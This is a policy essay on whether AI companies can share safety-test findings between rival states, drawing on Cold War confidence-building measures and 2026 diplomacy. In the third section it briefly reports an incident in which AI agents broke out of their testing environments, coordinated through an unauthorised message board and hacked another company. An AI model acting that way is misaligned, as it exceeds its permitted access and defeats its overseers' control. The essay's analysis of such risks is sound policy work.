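# Can AI companies act as channels for international confidence building on AI risk?

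## Confidence building between states and where AI companies come in

A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that reduces the risk of accidental conflict by making a state's conduct or intentions easier for other states to understand. Such measures became common during the Cold War, when the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies opened an emergency line between Washington and Moscow, announced large military exercises in advance and invited foreign officers to watch them. Diplomats and researchers now discuss similar measures for artificial intelligence (AI). One large difference from the Cold War is that private firms build the most capable AI systems and therefore know the most about what those systems can do. This raises the question of whether the firms could help rival states understand each other by sharing the results of their safety tests with governments.

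The relevant firms are the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models or models close to them. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the West and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China.

### Why cautious states mistrust each other

Two neighbouring states can end up in a war that neither wants, a problem that scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. For example, one state might send 30,000 soldiers to train near the border. The other can count the soldiers but cannot see their orders, and an army gathering for an exercise looks much like an army gathering for an invasion. Waiting to find out is dangerous, so calling up its own reserves seems safer. But the first state then sees a mobilisation across the border and faces the same uncertainty. Reassurances do little to help, because a government planning an attack would offer the same ones.

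In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to states' imperfect information about each other's capabilities and intentions. They say misperception played a prominent part in causing both World Wars and several later conflicts. The paper came out of a workshop that OpenAI hosted with a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, so at least one frontier company has been interested in the subject for some years.

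AI adds a difficulty because a model that finds weaknesses in computer networks is equally useful for repairing and attacking them, whereas a tank division has few peaceful uses. A government that learns a rival has such a model has therefore learned little about the rival's plans. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about general-purpose technology. Mistrust can also undermine safety. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) describes a scenario in which American and Chinese developers both skip precautions because each believes the other would not reciprocate.

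Confidence-building measures are meant to give rival states better information about each other without resolving the rivalry itself. They usually have no legal force, so a government that would never stake its reputation on a treaty may try one, begin small and extend it later. But it can also drop the measure whenever it wants to register a protest. Some have still lasted surprisingly well. Shoker and colleagues note in their 2024 article that Russia kept sharing information about missile launches with the United States, under a Cold War arrangement, during its invasion of Ukraine.

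### The hotline and the Helsinki notices

The Soviet Union proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954, and experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 without result. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made clear that leaders needed a way to contact each other quickly. Eight months later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) in Geneva. It set up a telegraph line, with radio as a backup, "for use in time of emergency". Each government agreed to keep its own end working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader.

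The Washington–Moscow hotline carried messages quickly to a known reader, but it could not guarantee that they were true. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, the United States used it to keep the Soviet Union from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. Ships are hard to hide, so the useful part of such a message is the explanation of why they are moving.

The second example dealt with the soldiers at the border. In Helsinki in 1975, 35 states, some from each Cold War bloc and some from neither, adopted the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975). They agreed to notify one another at least 21 days before any military manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops, or as early as possible if they arranged it at shorter notice. Each notice would include the exercise's purpose, the states involved, the types and numbers of forces, the area and the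 expected dates. States would also invite foreign observers, though each host chose how many and on what terms.

The 21-day notice period was a compromise. A secret paper that the US Department of State (2014) later declassified records a proposal for 60 days' notice and a reply that 5 days would be adequate. The paper describes all the measures as voluntary, as both Washington and Moscow preferred, but notes that the text says states "will" notify rather than "may" notify.

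A notice of this kind works because other states can compare it with what they see. The neighbours can relax somewhat if 30,000 troops arrive in the announced place in the announced week, and can treat an unannounced arrival as a warning.

In January 1976, the British minister Roy Hattersley told Parliament that NATO members had already notified seven exercises (Hansard, 1976). The record after that is mixed. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel writing for the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference, counts 72 large manoeuvres notified between 1975 and 1986, with observers at 47. He calls the implementation limited and selective. Relations had soured over Afghanistan, Poland and new missiles in Europe.

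In 1986, with Mikhail Gorbachev in power in Moscow, the same states agreed on much stricter rules in Stockholm. They doubled the notice to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops and gave every state a right to demand an inspection, with inspectors arriving within 36 hours. In 1987, the first observers under these rules confirmed that states were complying. Richter concludes that the early measures could grow only once there was political will for détente. That seems right, and it should temper hopes for any measure that has to create that will by itself.

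### Official and unofficial channels

Both of those measures came out of Track I diplomacy, which means talks between governments and normally includes negotiations at the United Nations. In Track II, a term the American diplomat Joseph Montville coined in 1981, private individuals talk without official authority. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but officials attend alongside outside experts and speak for themselves rather than for their governments. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, cites as an example a dialogue on nuclear strategy between China and the United States that ran from 2004 to 2019 and brought serving officers and officials together with think-tank researchers. The talks that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization started in Track II and finished in Track I.

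A security forum here means any meeting where states discuss peace and security, whatever its track. Examples include the UN Security Council, which took up AI in September 2026, and unofficial dialogues on AI and national security. Company staff don't fit neatly into these tracks. An executive who briefs the Security Council takes part in a Track I meeting but has no power to commit any state. An engineer at a Track II meeting is supposed to speak in a personal capacity, but an unpublished test result belongs to the engineer's employer.

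Unofficial channels can do four separate jobs, and arguments about them often go wrong by treating the jobs as one.

When official talks break down, people who still meet privately can pass on what their side is doing and how it sees the other side. Jennifer Staats of the United States Institute of Peace considers this perhaps the most important strength of Track 1.5.

**Developing shared technical concepts.** Governments cannot agree on a limit or a warning sign if they mean different things by the words. "Autonomy" in weapons, for instance, still has no agreed definition. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts from several countries write glossaries of AI safety terms, partly because writing them together would itself be a form of cooperation.

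**Testing proposals.** A participant can propose an idea that no minister has approved, hear the objections and take home a better version, without embarrassing any government if the idea fails.

**Working relationships** develop as the same people meet over years and learn whom to call and how far to trust what they hear. Guest and colleagues warn that participants should understand how little influence some of their counterparts have, or trust will suffer when a counterpart's employer does the opposite of what the counterpart favoured.

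These jobs require different amounts of trust in the company. A listener who doubts a company's honesty will get little from its report about an unreleased model, but a Chinese expert can judge a proposed definition of a dangerous capability on its merits without trusting the American who wrote it. So a company that fails as a messenger might still be useful as a drafter. In either case, the work has to reach government officials. Staats finds that unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to the formal policy process, whether through private briefings, memos or participants who report back to their agencies.

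### What an evaluation finding is

Companies could bring evaluation findings to these meetings. These are results, relevant to safety or security, from tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some tests are standard sets of tasks with a score. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people or automated systems play the adversary and search for weaknesses. Findings about what a model can do are distinct from findings about what it tends to do, such as OpenAI's report that its model GPT-6 Astra respects security boundaries better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

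Testing whether a model can break into a company's computer network produces a finding about capability. The test uses a simulated network called a cyber range. The AI Security Institute, a research body within the British government, builds these ranges from machines, services and vulnerabilities that the model must get through without human help. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) gave the results for its hardest range so far, a network with relatively strong security and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

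The test conditions are as much a part of the finding as the score. The institute ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result does not describe what an ordinary customer could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), a news article on the test, adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. It also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. A foreign official who heard only that an American model can hack a corporate network would be more alarmed than the evidence warrants, while one who heard only that no security team was watching might not be alarmed enough.

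Such results are also weaker evidence when they are reassuring, although reassurance is what a nervous rival would most like to hear. A model that breaks in has shown that it can, at least under those conditions, but a model that fails may have lacked the right tools or instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that when red-teaming finds no risk, this does not mean the risk is low, especially if the testers had limited access or resources.

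### Why companies hold most of the findings

The states that negotiated over nuclear weapons also owned them, paid for the laboratories and classified the results, so a Soviet or American diplomat could ask a colleague in the same government what a warhead could do. Shoker and colleagues observe that governments alone carried out many of the successful confidence-building measures of the Cold War, and that measures for AI will need to involve others, including AI companies.

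A frontier company has access to a new model before anyone else does. It can run the model without safeguards, see how the model behaved during training and watch its own staff use it, and outsiders never see some of that use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers the models that companies use for their own engineering and research, and argues that the current lack of transparency about them prevents policymakers from assessing the risks. It sets out what developers should disclose about these models' capabilities, use, safety measures and governance.

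Governments hold some findings, as the British test shows. But that test used models built by a company, with the safeguards that the company normally controls turned off. Funding for government testers has also varied widely. In 2024 the British institute had £100 million, while the US Senate was discussing $10 million for its American counterpart. The line between company and state is also less clear in China, where Guest and colleagues judge that the government probably has more political influence over firms than the US government has over American ones.

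A Helsinki notice described a state's own conduct, while an evaluation finding describes a company's product, for which the company's home government may have no plans. It therefore isn't obvious that a test result can build confidence between two states as a notice did, but it could plausibly help in two other ways. First, it could inform both governments about a shared danger. If a model can help a criminal group attack power grids anywhere, or can escape its operators' control, both have reason to want to know, and learning it from the same evidence may bring their views of the risk closer together. Second, it could make a government's account of an accident more credible. Shoker and colleagues point out that if a developer has already disclosed a flaw that later causes an incident, a government that calls the incident a malfunction is easier to believe. The disclosure would then serve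 the same purpose as a Helsinki notice sent three weeks before troops moved.

### Four questions

Whether AI companies can serve as a channel between rival states depends on four conditions, and a company could meet some but not others.

An AI company is more useful as a channel if it knows something the other state needs. When an army held exercises, neighbouring states needed to know the dates and the number of troops. But the Chinese government can already read the British institute's results on the Astra models, and Chinese laboratories can run their own tests on any model they can obtain. A company could add unpublished information, such as results on models it has not released, safeguards that failed, or incidents inside the firm.

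A state that receives information from an AI company may struggle to verify it. Foreign observers could check a Helsinki notice against the troops in the field, but outsiders have no comparable way to check a test on an unreleased model. Shoker and colleagues warn that without access to actual testing, parties could bluff about their AI capabilities or play them down. Whether the state can believe the company then depends largely on whether the company can send a costly signal, meaning a statement or act that a dishonest sender would lose too much by imitating.

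A company may have to withhold some of what it knows. A full account of how a model broke into a network, for example, also shows readers how to break into networks. Guest and colleagues also worry that safety meetings could spread knowledge of how to build more powerful systems, and that officials at home could see a private expert's conversations with a rival as an unauthorised attempt at foreign policy.

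What an AI company tells diplomats may not reach anyone who can act on it. The 1963 hotline memorandum required the US and Soviet governments to deliver messages promptly to their leaders. Diplomats have no such duty to pass on what a company tells them, and most of them cannot order a test or call off a deployment.

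## Three answers to whether companies can be the channel

There are three main views on who should carry test results between rival states. Some people want AI companies to do it, because companies have the results and may be free to talk when officials are not. Others think that only governments can build trust between states. A third group wants companies to give their evidence to independent scientists or public institutes, who would explain it to both sides.

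The positions overlap in practice. Someone could favour direct calls between companies for warnings about accidents and still want governments to handle anything involving weapons.

### Companies should open the channel

The case for companies starts from how little governments know about the AI systems being built. The closest thing to a full statement of this case comes from the 2023 OpenAI–Berkeley workshop. Shoker and colleagues report that participants worried about the knowledge gap between technologists and policymakers. Officials will struggle to negotiate with a rival, or to reassure one, if they don't know what developers in their own country have built. For instance, if Chinese diplomats ask about a rumoured American model, their American counterparts may know only what newspapers have printed, while someone at the company could easily answer.

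Companies may also be able to talk when governments will not. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, called the Chinese military on a hotline, but the Chinese side refused to answer. Some researchers thought the Chinese military saw hotlines as a disadvantage because they made brazen behaviour seem normal. Another thought no Chinese officer wanted to take the message to the leadership. Engineers at rival companies would have less to fear from a phone call, though an engineer in Beijing would probably still want permission.

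This premise is weaker than it was in 2023, because the two governments have started talking about AI. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that after a three-day summit in Washington in September, both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and planned an AI dialogue for November. Economic officials had already discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving each other early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. Supporters of a company channel can reply that a hotline also existed during the balloon crisis, and that an official who answers the phone will still need a company to explain what went wrong.

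Companies can refuse to talk too. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model to the public. It set up a programme to help organisations strengthen their systems, and the programme grew to include 150 organisations in 15 countries. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) notes that none of these organisations was Chinese, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. The episode makes it hard to assume that companies will be more open than their governments, although a company can deny a rival its model and still share what it has learned about the model's dangers.

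The remaining premise is that companies everywhere would lose from a serious accident, and can help each other avoid one without giving away what makes their products good. Shoker and colleagues treat performance and safety as separate lines of research. For example, a company can explain how it trained a model to withhold details of bomb-building (a safeguard) without explaining how it trained the model in nuclear physics (a capability). They say this separation is why commercial developers are often willing to publish their safety research for anyone to use.

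The separation works well for refusals but much less well for tests of what a model can do. The British institute's finding that OpenAI's Astra models can break into a hardened network is a warning, but every competitor can also learn from it how far OpenAI has got.

### What the 2023 workshop proposed

OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab hosted the workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The proceedings list 23 authors with ten affiliations. Four are companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. The rest are university centres and think tanks. Some participants stayed anonymous, and the named authors wrote for themselves rather than for their employers.

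None of the ten organisations is Chinese or Russian, so the workshop is good evidence that competing Western companies can agree on a list with security experts, but little evidence that they could agree on one with a rival state, or even with that state's companies.

The participants identified six kinds of measure and concluded that either companies or governments could carry them out, but the details in the proceedings suggest a more uneven split between the two.

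| Measure | What a company could do alone | What it would need others for |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Explain how its own model behaved | Governments, to run the line and explain their military actions |
| Incident sharing | Tell other companies about a failure, even at an informal meeting | A trusted third party, to collect and check reports from many companies |
| System cards, which set out a model's uses, limits and test results | Write and publish them | Outsiders with access to the model, to confirm the results |
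| Watermarks and other records of where content came from | Mark what its own models produce | Other developers and governments, to use such marks as well |
| Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises, which rehearse a crisis | Invite outsiders to attack its model | Officials, to rehearse a crisis between states |
| Sharing of datasets and evaluations | Share tests, and examples of requests that a model should refuse | Government permission, where arms-export law covers the information |

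Companies have the most freedom in what they publish and the least in a crisis. Shoker and colleagues describe an accident that shows why. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 civilians. The ship's Aegis combat system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew accepted the first reading. The commander of a nearby American ship had correctly judged that the plane was civilian but kept quiet because he trusted the Aegis more than his own judgement. The makers of such a system could have told Iran how the misidentification happened, but not whether the United States had meant to attack, which a government in that position most urgently needs to know.

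System cards are the easiest measure for a company to complete by itself, and OpenAI and others were already publishing them in 2023. Outsiders have trouble confirming what they contain. The cards often describe the base model, before its final safety training, while the public gets only the later version. This makes it easier for rivals to bluff, so Shoker and colleagues recommend supporting the cards with joint red-teaming, which they say takes little background in machine learning. They give the example of Locked Shields, a large international exercise run by NATO's cyber defence centre that drew more than two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. Rivals would find such an exercise much harder to arrange, and the proceedings acknowledge that even simulations are difficult where trust is low.

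The participants left the basic terms of incident sharing open, though it looks like an obvious job for companies. They did not settle which behaviours would count as an incident, why a company would report one, or how anyone could ensure accurate reports while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy. They also could not say what would persuade states to join. One idea was to offer access to shared data and testing facilities to states that accept monitoring. This might attract a country with a small AI industry, but the United States and China already have plenty of data.

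The workshop also left out cyber risks. Shoker and colleagues explain that states already had legal manuals, NATO statements and a UN expert process on the subject, so it deserved its own forum. That was reasonable in 2023, but by late 2026 break-ins by AI models had become one of the main things a company might need to explain to a foreign government, so anyone using the list today would have to add to it.

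### Only governments can build the trust

People who hold the second view can accept nearly everything above about what companies know. But they object that a rival state worries mostly about what another government will do, and a company cannot make promises about that.

In 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, an assurance only governments could offer. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that this was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its restraint conditional on the other's. The two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. The statement still had value, but only because the leaders making it commanded the weapons.

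A company's home government can also overrule it. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against dangerous questions about cybersecurity and biology. On 12 June, the US government ordered it to restrict foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government had lifted the controls on Fable by mid-July but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. If Anthropic had promised a foreign ministry access to Fable when it released the model, it would have had to break that promise within the week.

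Another argument is that the companies lack accountability. Nobody elected them, and an executive who decides what a rival power should hear about American technology is in effect making foreign policy. This argument applies best to democracies. Russian and Chinese officials are more likely to object on grounds of sovereignty, which leads to the same conclusion.

A practical weakness of the second view is that official talks can fail when too few participants understand the subject. When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, the United States sent mainly technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation drifted into politics and trade as a result. Governments would need to bring in outside knowledge, and companies have much of it.

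### What three governments told the Security Council

Several governments explained their positions on 23 September 2026, when France convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face addressed the meeting and asked states to act. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments should take charge because the companies themselves were saying that preventing disaster could not be left to them. Russia, the United States and China each objected to different things.

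Russia's answer came closest to ruling companies out. Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that his country did not oppose multilateral dialogue on AI, including military AI, provided that it was inclusive, rested on consensus and took place between states. The Russian legal news agency РАПСИ quotes his speech at length in *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). He argued that these principles protect the interests of every UN member and make decisions more effective. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, also records his view that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control of AI.

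Repkin objected to the Security Council as much as to companies. He said Western states carry too much weight there, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have too few seats to be heard properly. He accused Western governments of holding closed summits on military AI without most developing countries. He wanted states to discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks in a new UN body on information security, and military AI in the Geneva group of government experts on autonomous weapons.

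The Geneva group's work gives the second view some support. According to Repkin, the group adopted a report by consensus in early September 2026 that includes a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems and shared understandings on international law and human control. The definition is not settled, but it is progress, and government experts can evidently do some of the conceptual drafting that people often assign to unofficial meetings.

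Russian officials have addressed the power of companies more directly elsewhere. *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov's view that AI should serve all countries rather than a narrow circle of states and corporations. This principle is hard to separate from Russia's interests. Russia has no company at the level of OpenAI or DeepSeek, so a forum of companies would leave it with little say, while a consensus-based forum would give it a veto.

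The American objection was to global rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that he did not see worries about losing control of AI as a reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure, and wanted allies and partners to share in the benefits.

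Kratsios had made a similar case in February, complaining in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that too many international forums, including the UN's dialogue on AI governance, keep up a "general atmosphere of fear". The administration also has a strategic reason, described in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). It is concerned that Russia and China could shape any standards that a transnational body wrote.

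None of this rules out exchanging information. The Nextgov headline suggests that the State Department sees value in coordinating on actual harms, and the United States agreed to the incident channel with China within days of Kratsios's speech. An American company that described a failed safeguard to Chinese experts would not obviously go against anything Kratsios said, but it would if it used the same meeting to call for binding international limits.

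China's ambassador, Fu Cong, focused on who controls the technology. He said all countries should be free to choose which AI technology to use, and he warned against forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". He urged countries to promote open-source models, which users can download and modify. Most Chinese developers release such models. In Xinhua's account, he also called for international solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight.

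Fu's argument leaves room for companies, but the terms of their involvement would matter. If an American firm sent warnings about a model it would not let Chinese institutions use, that could look in Beijing like the hegemony he described. An exchange that included DeepSeek or Moonshot as an equal and welcomed open models would be easier to accept.

The three objections differ, so they do not make a single case for leaving everything to governments. Repkin wanted inclusive talks under UN processes, while Kratsios was wary of where talks in such forums lead. The new channel between Washington and Beijing is intergovernmental but not inclusive, so it meets only part of Russia's criteria. A modest, carefully designed exchange among companies might overcome the American and Chinese objections, but it would have no standing under the Russian one.

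### Companies supply the evidence and others carry it

In the third view, companies provide the evidence and others present it. A company would give outsiders its findings, or better still let them run their own tests. People with no product to sell would then explain the results to governments, which would decide what to do. Governments would still benefit from the company's knowledge but would have less need to trust its word.

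Some of this already happens. The British AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's Astra models and published the results itself. In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel on AI gave an account of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face. Diplomats arriving for the General Assembly could read about it from a body of scientists, and Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, spoke at the Security Council meeting soon after the account appeared. These examples show that the arrangement is feasible, but not that it has made any two governments trust each other more.

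Guest and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describe how unofficial meetings of this kind could work. Most participants would have a technical background, none would officially represent a government, and they would include people from at least the United States and China. Organisers would look for non-partisan funding and a fairly neutral location such as Singapore or Switzerland. They might also invite experts from other countries so that the meeting looked less like a contest between two powers. Participants would work on technical problems together instead of bargaining. They could use what they heard but not reveal who had said it.

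Guest and colleagues would also concentrate on the danger that a highly capable AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, because such an accident could hurt everyone. They would avoid dwelling on military uses, since people tend to think about national security in terms of winners and losers. This probably makes for better conversations, but it also means that the experts would have least to say about what most worries defence ministries.

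Independence is harder to arrange than this design might suggest. Guest and colleagues expect the Chinese government's influence over firms to extend to the people who attend. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, one of China's leading AI developers when they wrote, receives money from the central and city governments. Those ties may limit what its researchers can say, and they affect how foreigners interpret it. Keeping the list of participants private makes it easier for some to attend, but people outside may then take the meeting less seriously. Guest and colleagues suggest publishing some names, and perhaps a summary of the discussion.

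MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July 2026, prefer experts who work inside government. They were responding to an agreement that Trump and Xi had reached in Beijing in May to hold official talks on AI. They want specialists from key agencies in both countries to meet often and exchange ways of testing models, attacking them to find weaknesses and reducing the risks. Their initial list of subjects is short:

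- AI that helps people attack computer networks
- AI that helps people make or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- unreliable AI, such as a model that writes faulty code or gives mistaken advice, where the result could be catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure

MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Each country would adopt the precautions it thinks sensible, whatever the other does, instead of trading concessions. They would exclude from the talks export controls on chips, Chinese access to American models and any pressure on China over open-source models. Each of those subjects could turn a technical meeting into a trade dispute, as happened in Geneva.

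Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, would aim for agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes the two governments can define red lines, for instance on AI-enabled cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both proposals go too far for now, because red lines would require a minimum of trust that the exchanges have yet to build. Building trust through exchanges first seems sensible, since the Helsinki notices also began small. But exchanging testing methods may not do much to reassure a rival that already fears an attack.

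The Brookings plan only partly fits the third view, because government specialists are not independent scientists. They have more direct access to decision-makers than the private experts Guest and colleagues have in mind, but they are less free to suggest ideas their minister would dislike. They would still depend on companies for much of the evidence. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a new executive order that sets up a framework for companies to work with the US government on their models' risks, through which officials could get this evidence. Triolo goes further and says that both countries need "lab-level expertise" in the discussions.

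Public institutes are a possible compromise because they employ technical staff and report to governments, but they have drawbacks as intermediaries. China was not a member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when it launched in November 2024. Officials in Beijing could reasonably see the British institute as part of an allied government, even if it is independent of OpenAI. An intermediary also adds delay, which matters little for a research finding but a great deal for an incident in progress. And a company that controls access to its model can still influence which facts the intermediary sees.

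### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much power unelected executives should have. A good deal of it is about facts.

People disagree about why past expert diplomacy worked. If it worked because scientists could speak independently of their governments, company employees are poor successors. If it worked because participants had access to secret knowledge or to their own leaders, companies look better on secret knowledge and probably worse on access to leaders. Guest and colleagues credit international networks of experts with helping nuclear arms control. But they also note that Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both Cold War blocs, had closer government ties than the Americans did, so independence cannot be the whole explanation.

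Another dispute is over whether outsiders can check a company's findings. They can download many Chinese models and repeat a test, though a developer might have a stronger, unreleased version. The leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, so Chinese experts have to rely more on what those companies tell them. If others could confirm a result without being given the model, companies could speak to a rival directly and expect it to listen. If confirmation requires an inspector with special access, the third view is stronger, provided that both governments can accept the same inspector.

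It is also unclear whether a company could disclose enough to be useful. American arms-export rules restrict what companies may tell foreigners about certain weapons and related technology. Shoker and colleagues say many AI developers avoid the problem by testing their models only with information the rules do not cover. The results that are easiest to share may therefore concern the less dangerous material. Guest and colleagues would keep their meetings to conceptual questions and bar technical specifics. This is safer, but a government alarmed by a particular model will want specifics about it. Officials, unlike companies, can exchange secrets under their own authority if they decide the benefit is worth the risk.

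Finally, the three camps disagree about how far to trust companies whose interests conflict with candour. A company may want to reassure a foreign government because it sells there, or to alarm its own government because it wants support against a competitor. Supporters of a company channel expect the shared fear of accidents to outweigh such motives. Supporters of an independent carrier would rely on outside testers and separate funding, while those who trust only governments doubt that either safeguard is enough. The best evidence would be how companies have handled findings that were bad for business, especially whether they published them or waited for outsiders to discover them.

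## What scientist exchanges did for nuclear arms control

People who want AI companies to talk to rival states often point to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists met outside formal negotiations and, by many accounts, helped their governments limit nuclear weapons. Some of these scientists were privately funded professors, and others were weapons designers. Four sets of exchanges between 1957 and the 1990s give a fair idea of what the scientists achieved, how far their governments controlled them, and which of their advantages an AI company shares.

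### Pugwash and the two treaties

In July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American businessman, paid for the meeting. It grew into the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, which continue today and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* reports that Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to talk about security when the conferences began. The conferences led to smaller groups, including a Soviet–American study group on disarmament, and many participants also met informally.

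They mostly exchanged arguments. Rani finds no evidence that either government used the conferences to pass on information about its plans for missile defence.

Admirers credit the Pugwash meetings with a part in the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* says the meetings laid the groundwork for agreements including the 1963 treaty. But scientists working for governments did much of the technical preparation. In the summer of 1958, official teams from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union met in Geneva and agreed on a network of stations to detect tests.

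According to William Sweet's short history, printed with von Hippel's *Arms Control Physics* (1989), as soon as diplomats began negotiating that October, the American side presented new evidence that the network might need more stations, and asked whether a country could hide a test in a large underground hole. The Soviet side found it hard to believe that a government would change its position on such an important matter because of a scientific finding. An AI company could easily meet the same suspicion if it called a model safe in March and dangerous in May.

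By 1963, the Soviet Union was willing to allow three inspections on its territory, but the United States wanted six. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, so it needed no inspectors or stations inside either country. Private talks may have helped the two sides understand each other, but the claim that Pugwash made the treaty possible is weak, because the negotiators avoided the technical problem instead of solving it.

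The case that scientist exchanges helped is stronger for the ABM Treaty. Anti-ballistic missiles shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, but American scientists argued that such defences would make both the United States and the Soviet Union less safe. If the Soviet Union built a good defence, the United States would build more missiles to overwhelm it. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defences would then have to stop only the missiles the other side had left.

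Many Soviet scientists were unfamiliar with this way of thinking. Rani, relying mainly on the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, reports that the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Von Hippel says two senior scientists then helped persuade the Soviet government: Lev Artsimovich, who ran the Soviet fusion programme, and Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The treaty allowed each country to defend only two sites, and they cut this to one in 1974.

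For Pugwash to have caused the treaty, Soviet scientists had to change their minds, tell their leaders, and persuade them. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Two Americans who met the head of the Soviet delegation before and after he changed his mind attributed the change to the meetings. There is very little record of Soviet scientists making the argument directly to their leaders, although they had the connections to do so. The leaders also had other reasons to sign. They wanted an arms control agreement, they could hear the same argument from American officials, and they may have lost faith in the technology.

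According to Rani, Soviet leaders would have accepted limits anyway if all their technical advisers had become pessimistic about missile defence, but the scientists' warnings were probably crucial if some advisers were still optimistic. Rani considers these two possibilities about equally likely, so even on this fairly sympathetic account, the chance that Pugwash was decisive is no better than about half. The treaty improved relations, but Rani doubts that it slowed the arms race much, since neither country was close to building a defence that worked against a full attack.

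### How free the delegates were

One objection is that the Soviet delegates could not speak for themselves. Their government decided who could attend, kept them under surveillance and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda. The government had loosened its control by the time the delegates began discussing missile defence, but at least one Soviet participant was a KGB agent.

This control made honest conversation harder, but it also meant that Soviet leaders paid attention to the meetings, which gave the meetings more influence than they would have had if governments had ignored them. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defences and a Soviet military official argued against it. Soviet leaders learned of the disagreement. Officials also attended a meeting of the smaller study group that December.

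The Americans were not entirely independent either. American delegates sometimes stayed in close contact with the White House so that foreigners would take them more seriously (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019, *Article Review Forum No. 852*). In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade members of a government advisory board from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

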